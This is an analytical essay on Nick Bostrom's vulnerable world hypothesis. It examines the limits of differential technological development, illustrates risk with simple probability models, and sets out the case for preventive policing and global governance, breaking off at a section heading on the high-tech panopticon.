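# The vulnerable world hypothesis and the limits of differential technological development

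## What the vulnerable world hypothesis says

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world acquires far stronger policing and global governance than it has now. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named and formulated the hypothesis in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bertrand Russell had already raised the worry in November 1945, when he asked the House of Lords whether a scientific society can continue to exist or must "inevitably bring itself to destruction" (Hansard, 1945). Many others discussed the idea after Russell, but Michael Nielsen writes in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) that he knows of no in-depth analysis before Bostrom's.

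One remedy Bostrom considers is a policy he had proposed years earlier, differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. How much this policy could achieve depends on what kind of vulnerability the world has and how long the vulnerability lasts.

### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball is an idea, discovery or invention. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been gray (moderately harmful or a mixed blessing). A black ball is a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck because he sees little sign that people have been careful about what they invent. Nobody can put a ball back in the urn. He uses "technology" broadly,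 so a scientific idea, an ideology or a way of organizing people could also be a black ball.

Nick Bostrom illustrates the hypothesis with an alternative history of the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. In his "easy nukes" thought experiment, Bostrom imagines that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough.

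Szilard would first have tried to keep the method secret. But if he had asked other physicists to stop publishing without explaining why, few would have stopped, and explaining why would have spread the secret. Meanwhile, physics would have advanced until any inventive student could work out the method.

So Szilard goes to President Roosevelt with Einstein's help, and the government bans nuclear physics outside its own secure laboratories. It has to close university departments without explaining why. The displaced physicists speculate about the reason, and some guess correctly and tell others. Others may publish on principle because they think the ban is wrong. If 500 people know the secret and each has an independent 1 percent chance of publishing it, the chance of a leak is above 99 percent. Even a perfect American ban would leave foreign physicists free to make the same discovery.

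Confiscating the ingredients would work no better, because broken glass is everywhere, people would hide batteries, and no civilization can give up metal. Political support for such measures would probably emerge only after several cities had been destroyed. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, the survivors live without glass or electricity, the police raid constantly, and anyone caught with banned materials is executed on the spot. In the pessimistic scenario, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb anymore.

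Chris Anderson of TED objected to Bostrom on stage in 2019 that if nuclear explosions were so easy, they would have happened by accident long ago and nobody would be here to discuss them. Bostrom replied, according to the transcript on Amara, that some things are easy to do on purpose but never happen by chance. Anybody can stack ten blocks, for example, but nature does not produce such stacks. Nielsen gives a similar answer. Random processes explore only a tiny part of the possible arrangements of matter, while a person who understands the physics can search for the dangerous ones directly. He also calculates that the energy of a one-kiloton explosion would cost roughly $50,000 as electricity at wholesale prices, so energy is not what makes nuclear weapons expensive. These arguments remove one reason for thinking that an easy weapon of mass destruction is impossible, but they do not show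 that one is possible.

### The exact claim

In terms of the urn, the hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom also gives a version without the metaphor. If technological development continues, people will at some point attain capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely". The claim allows one exception, for a civilization that "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That condition is his name for the present world order, and it has three features:

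1. Limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even where more than 99 percent of the population strongly disapproves of the act.
2. Limited capacity for global governance. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems or protect global commons, particularly where states see vital security interests at stake.
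3. Diverse motivations. Many people and states act to a substantial degree out of self-interest, and a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" for the absence of any authority above states. Bostrom's term, the "semi-anarchic default condition", also covers a lack of control inside them. Even well-run states fail to prevent some murders. Civilization survives these failures because one murderer can usually kill only a few people.

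Devastation means a destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50 percent in world economic output that lasts for over a decade. Fifteen percent is more than double the share of humanity killed by the two world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic combined. The Great Depression cut world output by an estimated 15 percent or less, and output mostly recovered within a few years.

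Bostrom sets the bar below human extinction, though he mentions a version of the hypothesis that sets it roughly there. He chooses the lower bar because he wants to know when life in the default condition would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to leaving it. He thinks even people who are highly suspicious of state surveillance would accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. The lower bar also makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy, so someone can accept it and still doubt that any technology will end the human species.

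The hypothesis describes only what happens if development continues and the default condition persists, so it does not imply that civilization is doomed. When Anderson said a black ball would "inevitably" bring destruction, Bostrom corrected this to "by default".

Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question. He holds only that the available evidence makes it unreasonable to be at all confident that the hypothesis is false. *How vulnerable is the world?* (2021), by Bostrom and van der Merwe, takes the same position. According to Amara, when Bostrom was asked at TED whether ours is a vulnerable world, he answered, "It's hard to say." He said that the urn might well hold several black balls, and also some golden ones that would help protect against them, but that he did not know in which order they would come out.

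This is a weak claim, but it counts against assuming that society can always deal with the harms of an invention after its release, which requires a confidence that Bostrom calls unreasonable. Nielsen approves of leaving the question open, though he finds the definition somewhat problematic because it describes a civilization mostly by what it lacks, and "governance" or "diverse motivations" might have no clear meaning for beings very different from humans. This problem matters much less for claims about humans than for claims about intelligent species in general.

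### Four types of vulnerability

In a Type-1 vulnerability, mass destruction becomes so easy that actors in the apocalyptic residual make devastation extremely likely. Bostrom's example is "easy nukes". Each bomb would ruin only one city, but among billions of people there would plausibly be hundreds who would each destroy a city without coordinating.

The more destructive a technology is, the harder it can be to use and still qualify. If five semi-skilled people must work for a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive, and the case might not qualify. If the same five people could spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions after one release, it would qualify, because only one group anywhere would have to succeed. Such groups have existed, for example the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda, which both sought nuclear and biological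 weapons.

In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors can devastate civilization and have incentives to do so, even if their motives are ordinary. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s both superpowers had nuclear forces, notably missiles on submarines, that could survive an attack and retaliate, so neither could gain safety by striking first. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, the side that struck first could have survived relatively unharmed, and mutual fear might have started a war that neither side wanted.

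In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many actors each gain from doing slight damage, and the damage adds up to devastation. In the hypothetical "worse global warming" example, the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than it really is, so temperatures rise by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. Fossil fuels are also more plentiful, and clean energy is more expensive.

The remaining category, Type-0, covers accidents, in which a technology carries a hidden risk and well-meaning, well-coordinated people cause devastation by using it. Bostrom introduces the category with two episodes from nuclear history. In 1942 Edward Teller wondered whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations indicated that it would not. In 1954 American scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons for the Castle Bravo test and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one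 isotope of lithium would not contribute. If the mistake had been in the earlier calculation and the atmosphere had been flammable, all life on land would have ended in 1945.

Yet Bostrom does not count this scenario, "Castle Bravissimo", as a clean Type-0 case. The leaders of the Manhattan Project might have gone ahead even if they had known of a 1 percent risk, because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. Competition would then be part of the cause, which would make the case Type-2a. He sees the same pattern in a possible race to build machine superintelligence, where the leading developer may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to a rival willing to take greater risks. His example of a true Type-0 disaster is "surprising strangelets", in which a physics experiment turns ordinary matter into an exotic form called strange matter and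 destroys the planet. Physicists put the chance of this at practically nothing, but Bostrom argues that their analysis, like the Castle Bravo calculation, could contain an error.

### How a vulnerability opens and closes

A vulnerability may be temporary or permanent. In "easy nukes" it begins when somebody discovers the easy method. It ends if technology makes it reasonably affordable to keep nuclear explosions from causing unacceptable damage. It also ends if civilization regresses so far that nobody can produce the explosions, though finished bombs might outlast the ability to make new ones. If no protective technology is possible and no such regress occurs, the world is permanently vulnerable. Bostrom thinks protective technology may be impossible for nuclear weapons.

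A technology is a black ball because of what it does by default to the civilization that draws it, given the protection that civilization has at the time, so defense against it may still be possible. An engineered virus might devastate a world that needs a year to make a vaccine but do far less harm in one that needs a week. The hypothesis therefore leaves open how long the danger lasts. It could be true whether the vulnerability lasts five years or forever, though the two cases call for very different policies.

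### Four routes to stabilization

Closing a vulnerability is one way to safety. Another is to stabilize the world while the vulnerability remains, by changing the default condition enough that catastrophe does not follow. Bostrom considers four routes to stabilization:

1. Restrict technological development.
2. Change people's motives, so that the world no longer contains a large population with the full human range of them.
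3. Establish extremely effective preventive policing.
4. Establish effective global governance.

Bostrom thinks that only preventive policing and global governance together could provide a general remedy, and that the policing could involve constant surveillance of everyone. He says that both carry serious dangers. He does not judge whether the benefits would outweigh those dangers, and he does not conclude that the world should build either.

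Bostrom expects little from changing people's motives, especially against Type-1 vulnerabilities. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from them by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many willing people a given black ball would need to cause destruction. It might be one or many thousands, and he treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely, so the risk grows with the logarithm of the residual's size. Halving a residual of a thousand people lowers the risk by log 2 / log 1,000, or about 10 percent, and halving a residual of a million lowers it by about 5 percent. Type-2b vulnerabilities are hardly easier to address this way, since a private gain of less than 1 percent of annual income might tempt half the world's people into a harmful act. Changing motives is more promising for Type-2a, where a more peaceable attitude in a handful of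 governments could make a large difference.

Bostrom rejects a general halt to invention as unrealistic and, if it succeeded, catastrophic. He thinks restricting particular technologies makes more sense. For example, he would discourage research into laser isotope separation, because a cheaper and more compact way to enrich uranium would remove an obstacle to building bombs.

Differential technological development extends this idea from single technologies to the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom introduced it in *Existential Risks* (2002), arguing that if a technology is commercially attractive and needs no rare materials or large factories, no ban on it will be completely effective. With some technologies, a single violation could be fatal. But people can influence how fast technologies develop, and perhaps in what order, so he proposed slowing the dangerous ones and speeding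 up the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, this means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. Advances that help offense and defense equally are generally neutral for security.

In the same paper, Bostrom recommended some technologies, including surveillance and superintelligence, because they could help against many threats. He granted that superintelligence has its own dangers but thought humanity would have to face them at some point anyway.

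In 2019 Bostrom extended the principle of differential technological development, which had concerned threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential, to cover technologies that could devastate civilization without ending it. He also defended it against the fatalist objection that people will eventually develop everything they can, arguing that the timing would still matter. Ideally, a protective technology arrives before the danger it protects against, and the time between the two is a defensive lead. If the danger comes first, the lead is negative, and the aim is to keep the gap short enough for civilization to get through it with other countermeasures or luck.

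Differential technological development makes no sense in Bostrom's original urn metaphor, where no one can tell a ball's color before drawing it. He therefore gives the balls textures that correlate with their colors, so that a person can get clues about a ball by touching it before drawing it. He also ties some of the balls together with elastic bands, because one invention often leads to others. How well anyone can steer technological development depends on how much the textures reveal, and Bostrom admits that applying the principle correctly is a difficult strategic task.

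Nielsen also objects that Bostrom appeals to inventors and funders who care altruistically about the long term, but does not solve the problem of making protective work pay. Safety is often a public good, so markets undersupply it. Bostrom still thinks the policy is worth trying because even a little extra time can help, but he denies that the policy alone can solve vulnerabilities that last a long time.

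## Bostrom's argument that a lead for defense is not enough

Bostrom spends about a page of his 2019 paper on differential technological development. He devotes nearly all of it to explaining why the policy is worth pursuing, and one sentence to its limit, which is that it "does not on its own offer a solution" for vulnerabilities that last a long time. His case for policing and global governance depends heavily on that limit, because if better timing could deal with every dangerous technology, nobody would need to watch everyone to prevent its misuse.

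### What better timing achieves

Ideally, protection arrives before the threat. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, gives the example of encryption. Powerful quantum computers would break nearly all current encryption, so Google, the US National Security Agency and others are racing to deploy resistant encryption before such machines exist. Sandberg also imagines a history in which people invented vaccines before they began long sea voyages. Vaccines would then have prevented massive pandemics in the New World, and he sees no strong reason why they had to come later.

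If the danger comes first, a shorter gap before the defense arrives leaves less time for disaster. The date matters as well as the order, because an invention arrives in a particular political setting, as the atomic bomb did in the middle of a world war. Bostrom argues that if civilization is gradually getting better at handling black balls, people should want the riskiest technologies to come later. If it is getting worse, the same reasoning favors an earlier date. He adds that even if devastation were unavoidable, many people would prefer it to happen after they and their loved ones were dead.

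In note 34, Bostrom answers a common excuse, that if one scientist does not develop something, somebody else will. He replies that a scientist's work normally affects when a discovery happens, and that if it didn't, the work would waste time and resources and the scientist should stop for that reason. This reply is sound from society's point of view but weaker from the scientist's, since even a redundant discovery can bring a salary or a prize. However, the excuse fails for the people to whom Bostrom addresses the policy, because they care altruistically about the long term.

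In the same note, Bostrom explains that a delay of a single month could matter if a dangerous technology carries a significant risk every month until people have developed and deployed effective defenses. He gives no figures, but suppose, for illustration, that the risk of devastation is 1 percent in each unprotected month. The cumulative risk over n months is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 45 percent for a gap of 60 months and about 21 percent for a gap of 24 months. Cutting one month from the 60-month gap lowers the risk by about half a percentage point. If devastation means 1.2 billion deaths, which is 15 percent of eight billion people, cutting that month saves more than six million lives in expectation.

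A monthly risk of 1 percent is not extreme by Bostrom's standards. In his example of a five-person team making a pathogen, he thinks civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years. A 50 percent chance of destruction within three years is a risk of almost 2 percent a month.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) applies similar mathematics to secret nuclear weapons programs. If R is the expected number of undetected attempts to build a bomb over ten years, the chance of at least one is 1 − e⁻ᴿ, so an R of 0.40 gives a chance of 33 percent. In this model, risk rises steeply if the international community delays ambitious detector upgrades beyond about the third year. The formula assumes that the attempts are independent of one another, but real decisions to build a bomb are not.

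A constant monthly risk is also a simplification. Bostrom expects that some black balls would at first need specialized equipment and expert skill, and that several years might pass before an average person could use them. In such cases the risk would start low and rise, so shortening the gap would remove the most dangerous months. In the meantime, laboratories could screen their staff more closely, and governments could prepare for the technique to spread.

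The gap closes only when people use the protection. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from using a weapon without a code. According to Sandberg, military resentment delayed the locks for many years after they became mandatory, and officers may have deliberately set the codes to a row of zeros.

### When protection comes very late or never

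Bostrom names two cases in which differential technological development is not enough by itself. In one, adequate protection is much harder to develop than the means of destruction, so the gap between the two is very long. In the other, the gap never closes, because destruction still has the advantage at technological maturity. He defines technological maturity in note 35 as having capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest levels that could ever feasibly be reached.

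At the illustrative risk of 1 percent a month, the cumulative risk reaches 70 percent in 10 years and 97 percent in 30 if protection never comes. Delaying the danger by 36 months would then lower the risk over the next 30 years only from 97 to 96 percent. By contrast, shortening the gap by 36 months, from 60 to 24, cuts the risk by more than half. The policy does little better when the gap is very long. Halving a gap of 60 years lowers the risk before protection arrives only from 99.9 to 97 percent.

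Partial protection helps more, but the risk still accumulates over time. If a defense reduced the monthly risk to a tenth of a percent, the cumulative risk would be 30 percent over 30 years and 70 percent over a century. How long a gap civilization can tolerate therefore depends on the monthly risk. At one chance in 10,000 a month, the risk over 30 unprotected years would be only about 3.5 percent.

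When defense is at a permanent disadvantage, there is a deeper problem that more effort cannot fix. A defensive lead only means that the defense arrives before the weapon. Sandberg discusses what Bostrom has called the technology completion conjecture, the idea that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases. If that is right, both the weapon and the best possible defense against it will eventually exist, and only their relative strength will matter. Changing the order of invention could then at most postpone the problem.

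The order in which technologies arrive could still have lasting effects. Sandberg suggests that if people had developed space rockets before they discovered radioactivity, there might have been settlements beyond Earth by the time nuclear weapons appeared, and a nuclear war would have been much less likely to end the species. But such settlements would not stop a war from killing 15 percent of the people on Earth, so they would do little to prevent devastation as Bostrom defines it. A lead could also give governments time to build institutions that outlast it, though the lasting protection would then come from the institutions.

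Bostrom's claim about the limits of differential technological development is close to true by definition. If adequate protection is unavailable for decades, speeding up its development has not solved the problem. The claim's significance depends on how many possible dangers are like this, which Bostrom does not estimate. His one real-world candidate is nuclear weapons. Evidence on whether protection usually catches up with destruction therefore matters a great deal.

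### Fewer attackers or stronger defenses

Bostrom expects little from shrinking the apocalyptic residual because he treats each order of magnitude in the number of attackers required as about equally likely. Although he doesn't do so, the same assumption can be used to compare having fewer attackers with having stronger defenses.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an apocalyptic residual that no punishment would deter. One in a million would be 8,000 people worldwide. A technology creates a Type-1 vulnerability only if enough attackers exist to use it, so the number required lies between 1 and 8,000. On his assumption, the chance that x attackers are enough is log x / log 8,000.

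With 4,000 attackers instead of 8,000, this chance is about 92 percent, so halving the residual cuts the risk by about 8 percent. If the residual stays at 8,000 but a new defense makes ten times as many attacks necessary, devastation occurs only if 800 attackers would have been enough before. The chance of that is about 74 percent, so the defense cuts the risk by about 26 percent.

Removing nine-tenths of the residual would have the same effect. Engineers and doctors can often see how to make an attack ten times less effective, but nobody knows how to change the minds of nine out of ten people who want to destroy civilization. Protective technology therefore looks like the better investment, but its benefit also grows only with the logarithm of the improvement. A hundredfold improvement in defense would still leave about half the risk, and a thousandfold improvement almost a quarter.

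These percentages depend on the assumed range, as one of Bostrom's examples shows. He imagines a technology that makes it easy for an average person to kill at least a million people, and suggests that it may be roughly as likely to let that person kill one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive. If each attacker struck once and no two attacks killed the same people, killing 1.2 billion people would take 1,200 attackers in the mildest case, and 120, 12, two and one in the others. A residual of 8,000 attackers is enough in all five cases, and so is a residual of 4,000, so halving the residual would not remove any of them. A tenfold defense would raise the requirement in the mildest case to 12,000 attackers, which is more than the residual of 8,000, and so would remove one case in five.

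### What protection can do against each type

Sandberg calls a protective technology "safety" technology if it modifies the dangerous one, as permissive action links do. It is "defensive" if it reduces the harm without modifying the dangerous technology, and "substitute" if it provides the same benefit at less risk. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024) uses the same categories, and its model case is the development of low-emission energy to limit climate change. Bostrom does not systematically discuss what protective technology could do about each of his four types of vulnerability, but his examples suggest some answers.

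For Type-1 vulnerabilities, Bostrom recommends speeding up disease monitoring, public health capacity and better air filtration, all of which would make a biological attack less destructive. Safer substitutes help less, since a person who wants to kill millions has no use for them, but they can help indirectly by letting honest users give up a dangerous tool. Sandberg mentions vaccines for wild animals that spread by themselves on a modified virus, and suggests that researchers look for ways to deliver them without such a virus.

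A defense against Type-1 vulnerabilities would have to be extremely reliable. If 8,000 people each tried to destroy a city and defenses stopped 99 percent of them, 80 cities would still be lost. If they each tried to release a pathogen that could kill billions, the same success rate would be useless, because one release would be enough. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) makes a similar point about a future in which terrorists have advanced AI. Threats of retaliation do not work against such groups, so people would have to defend against each offensive technology, and the paper expresses pessimism that defenses would be good enough in every relevant domain. Some defensive work also helps attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that tools that find software flaws can help criminals exploit them, and cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the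 advantage in biosecurity.

**Type-2a.** It is harder to tell what protects against powerful states, because defenses can increase the risk of war and weapons can reduce it. Bostrom writes that missile submarines discouraged a first strike because they could survive one. Hardened missile silos could also survive an attack if there were enough of them, but an arsenal that large might have let its owner destroy the other side's weapons first. The United States briefly kept nuclear bombers in the air at all times, which was expensive and increased the risk of an accidental or unauthorized attack.

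Bostrom tells this history to explain Type-2a vulnerabilities, but it also suggests that a protective technology helps against them if it reduces every side's incentive to strike first, as submarines did. One that protects only its owner may increase that incentive. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also warns that if a leading military power expects its rivals to develop the same defenses, it may feel pressure to attack before it loses its advantage.

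Even a good technology of this type may not stay good. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who recalled that the United States, at one time in the Cold War, knew exactly where Soviet submarines were and could identify them by hull number. He also cites research suggesting that advances in sensors, drones and AI now threaten nuclear deterrence, especially for states with small arsenals.

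Substitutes are the natural remedy for Type-2b vulnerabilities. In Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario, part of the problem is that clean energy is expensive, so cheaper clean energy would make such a vulnerability less severe. Sandberg reports that the price of solar modules falls by about 20 percent each time the total volume shipped doubles. At that rate, ten doublings reduce the price by almost 90 percent.

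A substitute changes what people gain from the harmful act, so nobody has to make them more altruistic. But a clean option that is nearly as cheap as the dirty one may not be enough, because even a very small private gain might tempt billions of people. It would have to be at least as attractive, or governments would have to make up the difference with taxes or subsidies. However, protection does not have to be complete, because dangerous emissions take time to build up, and Bostrom says the world could tolerate a few polluters who escape the rules. This tolerance is a large advantage over a Type-1 vulnerability in which one attacker can destroy everything, and it makes Type-2b the most promising type for differential technological development.

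**Type-0.** Nobody can design a defense against a danger that nobody has noticed. Bostrom suggests viewing Type-0 as the limiting case of Type-1, where devastation requires no ill-intentioned people at all, so reducing the apocalyptic residual would do nothing. Knowledge that arrives before the technology is in use could help. Better measurements of lithium, for example, could have warned the scientists before the Castle Bravo test. If an experiment started turning the planet into strange matter, no defense would work, so the only protection would be to discover the danger beforehand.

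### Why the other targeted measures are partial too

Bostrom considers several other measures that stop short of mass surveillance, and he finds that none of them is a general solution.

The "easy nukes" story shows how secrecy and limits on materials can fail. Secrecy can also backfire. When scientists debated whether to publish certain research on bird flu, the controversy may have drawn more attention to the results than quiet publication would have. Restricting access works well against some threats, though current controls have gaps. Since the 2001 anthrax attacks, American institutions that handle dangerous pathogens have had to assess the people who work with them. But Bostrom points out that a bad actor can look for a country with looser rules. These controls also focus on samples of microbes, although information and techniques are increasingly the main concern.

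Deterrence fails against members of the apocalyptic residual, who would act even if certain to be caught. One actor's caution barely reduces Type-1 and Type-2b vulnerabilities, since others can carry on as before. It could prevent a Type-0 disaster, but only if less careful people did not go ahead afterward. Risk assessment reduces risk only if it leads somebody to take another measure, and publishing the assessment may give attackers ideas.

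These measures can buy time, as differential technological development can, and they can also make that strategy more effective. For example, if access controls keep a biological technique within a few laboratories for five years, vaccine developers have five more years to prepare. Several partial measures together might therefore achieve much more than any of them alone. Bostrom objects to each measure separately, which leaves open how much protection a good combination would provide. His objections do show that no combination is likely to hold indefinitely against a technology that is easy to use, made from common materials and impossible to defend against.

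### Would success make the hypothesis false?

Suppose differential technological development worked perfectly, so that adequate protection was always in place before the danger arose, while policing, global governance and human motives stayed as they are now. It is not obvious whether the vulnerable world hypothesis would then be false, or whether it would be true and the policy would have stabilized the world.

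Under Bostrom's definition, the hypothesis seems false in the imagined case, because development continues and the default condition persists, but devastation never becomes extremely likely. Nobody has stabilized the world in his sense either, since that requires leaving the default condition. Yet he discusses differential technological development among the ways of achieving stabilization, under the heading of restricting technology. A complete halt to invention belongs there because it would remove the hypothesis's condition that development continues, whereas changing the order of inventions would leave that condition in place.

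The astronomer Milan Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that the phrase "technological development continues" is ambiguous. He thinks undirected invention is itself semi-anarchic, so reducing the randomness at its source would ease the default condition. On this view, the hypothesis could be true and steering technology would be one way to escape its consequences. Ćirković proposes a map of possible technologies, like the "tech trees" in strategy games, that would show where the black balls are so that people could leave them in the urn. He notes that a good car mechanic does not need to know each of a car's thousands of parts in detail, only how groups of parts work together and which are likely to fail.

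The analogy is not entirely convincing, because mechanics learn from cars that have already broken down. Ćirković answers doubts about whether such a map is possible by noting that people have wrongly called other things impossible. Auguste Comte, for example, claimed that nobody would ever know what distant stars are made of. But Ćirković admits that this does not prove the problem solvable. Sandberg gives an example of how badly experts can misjudge a technology. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret, and American engineers later used a translation of his book in developing the stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the risk comes from a technology's defining features, when progress is gradual, or when the technology spreads slowly.

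Nielsen offers a better way to understand the hypothesis. A technology's destructive power depends on what else exists. Fire, for instance, is much less dangerous in a society with fire-resistant materials, fire brigades and building laws. He therefore takes the hypothesis to be about whether civilization is likely to pass through a whole collection of technologies in which catastrophe is almost inevitable. Differential technological development is then an attempt to choose a route that avoids such collections.

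On this interpretation, Bostrom's two hard cases have different implications. If protection is merely slow to develop, enough early work on defense might produce it in time, so whether the hypothesis is true depends partly on what people do. If destruction has a decisive advantage at technological maturity, the hypothesis is true whatever the order of inventions, because every path that reaches maturity ends in a vulnerable world.

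Bostrom says that the strength of the reason his hypothesis gives for building surveillance and global governance is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. If success in developing defenses can lower that probability, each success also weakens the case for surveillance. Defensive research and surveillance are then partly alternatives, and a government needs to judge how well the research is going before it can judge how much policing it needs.

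### Are monitoring tools protective technology?

The boundary between the two approaches is hard to draw because some protective technologies are tools for watching people. Bostrom's examples include technologies that make it easier to detect secret weapons programs. Sandberg counts tools for monitoring compliance as safety technology, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* mentions surveillance when discussing how to accelerate defense. Nielsen asks whether people could develop "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic risks while giving very strong guarantees of liberty and privacy.

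Bostrom's broad use of the word "technology" makes the boundary even less clear. Near the end of the paper, he gives strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, as an example of differential technological development. Taken literally, this would make a new form of policing or a new international institution a protective technology too. Differential technological development could then include policing and global governance, so it would make little sense to call it insufficient without them.

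Bostrom's argument is clearer if "technology" means tools and excludes the authority to use them. A sensor that detects a hidden bomb workshop protects nobody unless the police can enter the building in time. If the workshop is in another country, somebody must have the power to make that country act. Research can supply the sensor, but preventive policing and global governance also require laws, trained people and political consent. Monitoring tools are therefore protective technology in that they make stabilization possible, but they do not achieve it by themselves.

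Surveillance and stronger state control carry dangers that vaccines and air filters do not. Better surveillance could help a despotic government resist rebellion, and Bostrom thinks that without reliable ways to settle international disputes, stronger control at home is as likely to worsen Type-2a vulnerabilities as to reduce them. He notes that the bloodiest wars between states have depended on the modern state's ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. A funder who supports "protective technology" in general may therefore be supporting technologies with very different risks.

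It is similarly unclear how far the policy includes slowing dangerous technologies. According to *Beyond Defensive Technology*, the programmer Vitalik Buterin's related idea of defensive acceleration emphasizes speeding up defense more than slowing down offense, whereas Bostrom emphasizes both. Sandbrink et al. include halting some risky technologies altogether. A permanent halt, if everyone observed it, could deal even with a weapon that no defense can stop, but it would mean never developing the technology rather than changing when it is developed.

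Stopping a dangerous project requires restraint from everyone able to carry it out, but a single willing funder can start a protective one. Sandberg points out that having many independent decision-makers therefore helps defensive research, even though it makes restraint fragile. If 20 funders each had an independent 10 percent chance of supporting a useful vaccine project, there would be an 88 percent chance that at least one would support it.

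### What Bostrom concedes

Bostrom still recommends differential technological development. He advises people not to work on biological weapons or on forms of geoengineering that would let individuals drastically alter the climate, and to think twice before speeding up DNA synthesis machines. He suggests that it may be prudent for anyone trying to protect civilization to start with partial solutions in the fields where black balls seem most likely. In biotechnology, governments and companies could track important materials and equipment, check customers and laboratory staff more carefully, and raise safety standards around the world. Research funders could ask whether the results would reduce the skill a terrorist needs.

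Bostrom warns that such measures cover only some scenarios and that their protection might be temporary. He writes that fundamental changes in policing and global governance may be the only way to gain a "general ability" to stabilize civilization against new technologies. But this does not show that civilization needs a general ability. If people turn out to face few dangers, and defenses against them can arrive within a few years, someone could accept Bostrom's account of the limits of differential technological development and still decide that this approach is enough.

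## The case for preventive policing and global governance

Preventive policing and global governance could work against many dangerous technologies at once, because they act on the people and states that would use them. A vaccine protects against one disease, and an air filter only against airborne dangers, so people who rely on such measures must foresee each new danger and find a new measure for it. The wider reach of policing and governance is the best reason to accept Bostrom's claim that only these two capacities together could protect civilization against dangerous inventions in general.

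Bostrom traces the world's exposure to two gaps: states cannot reliably stop individuals from causing mass destruction, and nothing can reliably stop states from doing so. Secrecy, access controls and deterrence all fail against some possible technologies, which leaves the option of stopping people who have the knowledge, materials and intent to cause mass destruction. Bostrom thinks that if both gaps were closed, the world could survive most vulnerabilities and keep inventing safely, even if the vulnerable world hypothesis is true.

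Preventive policing and global governance would protect against most vulnerabilities, but not all. Neither the police nor a world authority would have reason to prevent a Type-0 disaster, because nobody would have noticed the danger. The police also have to know what to look for. They could start watching for a dangerous method much sooner after it became public than anyone could develop a vaccine, but an inventor who kept it secret might attack before they knew it existed.

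### Which danger needs which remedy

Policing is the main remedy for Type-1 vulnerabilities. Whether a state could stop an attack in time depends on how long the preparations take, how visible they are, and how much they look like ordinary behavior. Bostrom finds it plausible that a state making full use of existing technology could deal with a considerable share of Type-1 cases.

Preventive policing can require extreme reliability. If 8,000 people each tried once to release a pathogen that could devastate civilization, the police could miss no more than about one attempt in 800,000, on average, and still keep the chance of disaster below 1 percent.

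The main remedy for Type-2a vulnerabilities is global governance, since a government that controls its own citizens perfectly can still start a war. In the "safe first strike" scenario, a world authority could order all states to dismantle their nuclear weapons and submit to inspections as intrusive as necessary, or it could keep its own arsenal in case a state secretly rebuilt one. Bostrom calls the solution "trivial" once effective global governance exists, so the difficulty is almost entirely in creating it. He mentions biological weapons, swarms of killer drones and AI as possible future sources of such a danger. Surveillance might help indirectly by making arms treaties easier to verify.

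Type-2b vulnerabilities usually call for global governance too. Governments can punish polluters after the fact, but they first have to agree on the rules, and each would gain by leaving the work to others. Bostrom describes an exception, "runaway mob", in which a mob keeps growing because it kills everyone who refuses to join. If an invention made it much easier for criminal organizations to grow, states might need far stronger policing to contain them.

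Some dangers require both preventive policing and global governance. Even if one malicious release of a biological weapon could kill billions, a state might refuse to monitor its citizens because its constitution protects their privacy. Since that refusal would endanger everyone else, Bostrom compares such a state, however well governed otherwise, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

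Suppose this state has 1 percent of the world's people and policing is perfect everywhere else. Eighty of the 8,000 potential attackers would remain free to act, and others could try to join them. If each of the 80 destroyed a city of five million, 400 million people would die, a third of the threshold for devastation. But if a single release could kill billions, perfect policing of the other 99 percent of humanity would achieve almost nothing. The more harm one attacker can do, the more the world needs some way to make the last state comply.

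### The High-tech Panopticon

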